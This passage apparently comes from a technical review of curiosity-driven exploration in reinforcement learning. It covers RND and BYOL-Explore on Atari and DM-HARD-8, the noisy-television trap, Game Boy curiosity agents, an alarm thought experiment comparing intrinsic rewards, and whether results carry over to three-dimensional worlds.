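A stream of varied images is harder for the predictor because it has so many to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues conclude that such a stream can still trap RND if it contains enough new images. Random pixels also trapped RND in Jarrett and colleagues' maze, especially when the agent could produce them at will. When noise appeared on a random quarter of frames, the agent still saw the rest clearly, whatever it did.

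RND can fail because noise keeps its bonus high or because familiarity makes the bonus disappear. In the maze without noise, RND explored everything and then stopped moving around because its bonus had vanished, as the bonus often did in NetHack. A result on one kind of noise is also weak evidence about another.

### BYOL-Explore in three dimensions

Guo and colleagues tested BYOL-Explore both on Atari and in a three-dimensional world. On the ten hardest Atari games, its average score nearly reached human level, with each game's score capped at human level. It did better than RND, ICM and an agent without a bonus, all using the same learner. These games had no sticky actions, which matters because the same bonus later did badly with them.

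The three-dimensional tests used DM-HARD-8, a set of eight tasks in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. The agent must handle objects in the right order to reach a large apple, the only source of reward. The objects' shapes, colors and positions change every episode. Without demonstrations or extra rewards for partial progress, strong learners such as R2D2 never earned a reward on these tasks. BYOL-Explore reached human level on most of them using only the apple's reward and its own bonus, and it outperformed RND and ICM. One agent learned all eight tasks at once.

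Moving from Atari to DM-HARD-8 changes the view, the controls and the variety of layouts at once. BYOL-Explore's success there shows that a prediction-error bonus can work despite all these changes, though a failure would have been hard to interpret. The success is also surprising, because lifetime bonuses often failed on MiniHack when every episode had a new map, and BYOL-Explore has no separate episodic bonus. But its predictions depend on a memory of the current episode. A room the agent has already seen should be easier to predict than one it has just entered, so the bonus may partly renew in each new layout. What the agent learns about handling objects also applies to later layouts, as messages did in MiniHack.

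New colors and shapes distract the agent less than a television with a remote control does. The agent can't predict the color of an object it hasn't seen, but the object presumably keeps that color for the rest of the episode, so the color surprises the agent only once. The remote control can produce a new surprise at every step.

On Atari, Guo and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered. Predicting one step ahead worked slightly better than predicting eight. Removing the rule that gives the agent a bonus only for errors above the running average made little difference. Replacing the slowly changing targets with fixed random ones made the agent much worse, even though random features had worked well in the large-scale study. That study mostly compared curious agents with random play, which is a lower standard.

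### Curiosity as a way to find lessons

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied curiosity methods to ten Game Boy games from five series, including Pokémon, Zelda and Bomberman. These games are two-dimensional but have many more kinds of interaction than a typical Atari game. Agents may explore the first game of each series without demonstrations or game-specific rewards. They then face 500 short tasks, such as unlocking a door or defeating an enemy with a bomb, both in the game they explored and in another from the same series.

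The curiosity agent received a bonus for screens unlike any it had seen:

r_int = 1 − (similarity to the closest earlier screen)

A screen with a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier one earns 0.05, and a similarity of 0.4 earns 0.6. Because the memory of earlier screens reset each episode, agents often settled on a single route to one large reward, such as the entrance to a new area. Ashok and colleagues therefore trained several generations of agents and filled each new generation's memory with all the screens that earlier generations had found. This gave the episodic bonus some of the effect of a lifetime bonus.

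The agents regularly found moves specific to a game's rules, including some that a language model playing the game did not know or could not perform reliably. Ashok and colleagues had a language model study the most interesting sequences and write a guide for each game. With the guides, task completion rose by 22% on some games but fell by 30% in the worst case.

Ashok and colleagues state that curiosity alone cannot clear these games. That is plausible, since finishing a long adventure requires much more planning than reaching one new screen. But their test of complete playthroughs does not test that claim, because the agent that failed to obtain its first Pokémon was a language model with memory and planning tools, not an agent driven by curiosity.

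### The alarm nobody inspects

A curious agent may fail in a game because its reward favors the wrong behavior or because it hasn't learned to maximize that reward. In their alarm example, Viteri and colleagues rule out the second explanation by considering what a perfect maximizer would do.

The agent chooses once between inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and play, which keeps a display lit. It initially assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on. After inspection, the display stays at 0. In play, the first symbol is random. At each later display step, the agent chooses either the pair 0 and 1 or the pair 2 and 3, and a fair coin determines which symbol of that pair appears. In both modes, display steps alternate with steps on which the agent hears whether the alarm is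 ringing.

The table works out what each choice earns on average.

| Reward | Inspection | Play | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, first 64 steps | About 15 or 16 | About 23 | Play |
| Surprise, undiscounted | 3 bits in total | 4 bits, plus 1 per display step | Play |
| Empowerment | 0 | 1 bit per display step | Play |
| Information gain, discounted | 1 bit at once, 1 bit later | 2 bits, all later | Inspection |

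An inspecting agent sees almost only zeros, so its count bonus of 1/√N soon shrinks. A playing agent can spread its observations over more symbols. The figure of 23 assumes that it always asks for 2 or 3.

Surprise measures in bits how unexpected an observation is, so a fair coin flip has one bit of surprise. The first observation has two bits in either mode, because all four symbols are equally likely. After that, the player's coin keeps producing surprise, while the inspector's dark display produces none. The agent gets no extra reward for the inspector's symbol, even though it answers a question about the alarm.

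The player can choose between two pairs of symbols, which gives one bit of control, or empowerment, while the inspector has none. Empowerment was a useful reward in Crafter, where control over possessions usually comes with progress, but here controlling the display brings no progress.

Information gain counts only changes in what the agent believes about the alarm, so the known coin earns no reward. Inspection then scores higher at every discount factor below 1 because the answer arrives sooner. Without discounting, both modes eventually yield two bits on average, so the objective no longer distinguishes them.

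The example depends on Viteri and colleagues' strict standard for missing information, which requires a policy's evidence to work in every possible world, including those in which the alarm rings very late. After any finite silence, the player can't distinguish such a world from one without a ring, so any rule for guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of them. On average, though, little uncertainty remains. After ten silent alarm steps, a player who skipped inspection would put the chance of a later ring at only 1 in 1,025, so someone who cares only about average uncertainty would find the player's loss small and temporary.

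The result applies only to optimal policies. An agent that is still learning might inspect by accident, and its training history would then contain the answer even if its final policy always plays. Viteri and colleagues also don't include RND or ICM in their list of objectives. With only four symbols, RND's prediction error would probably fade in both modes and leave the agent with no strong preference between them.

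### Bad objective or poor optimization?

A low game score can come from a weak bonus or a weak learner, and changing only the learner can help separate the two. If a better learner explores more with the same bonus, optimization was part of the problem. In the large-scale study, increasing the number of parallel copies of Super Mario Bros. from 128 to 2,048 helped curiosity-driven agents get much further, through 11 levels in all. MEME also improves on Agent57 on Atari with essentially the same bonus, which suggests that optimization was part of the problem there too.

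Mhammedi and Cohan's search succeeded while still using RND to measure novelty. RND's signal apparently contained more useful guidance than the original agents could use, although state resets also helped the search.

The failure on the noisy television, by contrast, came from the reward rather than the learner. BYOL-Explore found the action that produced random pixels almost immediately and kept choosing it, so it was maximizing its bonus very well. A stronger learner would probably have found that action even sooner. Only a different reward, such as BYOL-Hindsight's, could make it worthwhile for the agent to leave the television.

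### Which findings carried over

Exploration bonuses still helped in three-dimensional worlds. In the nine-room maze and DM-HARD-8, agents with a bonus reached rewards that agents without one never found. BYOL-Explore outperformed RND and ICM in both Atari and DM-HARD-8.

The ranking of intrinsic rewards is less stable in other environments. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 of them using the same learner, DreamerV3. The agents explored without pursuing points, then used what they had learned to plan for a task. In simulated robot control, many matched an agent trained on the task itself. On Craftax-Classic, the ranking changed, and the best reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's performance. Plain prediction error did very well there, while many rewards for varied states or distinct skills did no better than random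 exploration.

Several exploration methods that succeeded on Atari did not carry over to noisy or three-dimensional worlds. Prediction-error bonuses worked in deterministic games but failed when sticky actions made the same games random. RND could explore much of Montezuma's Revenge using only its bonus, but it made no significant progress in NetHack. Both ICM and RND did poorly in realistic scans of buildings.

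Jarrett and colleagues left NetHack, with its many dice rolls, to future work. Nobody appears to have checked whether RND agents are also drawn to danger, or unable to save keys for later, in first-person worlds. Nor does anyone seem to have tested whether BYOL-Explore would still reach the apple in DM-HARD-8 if a television were added.
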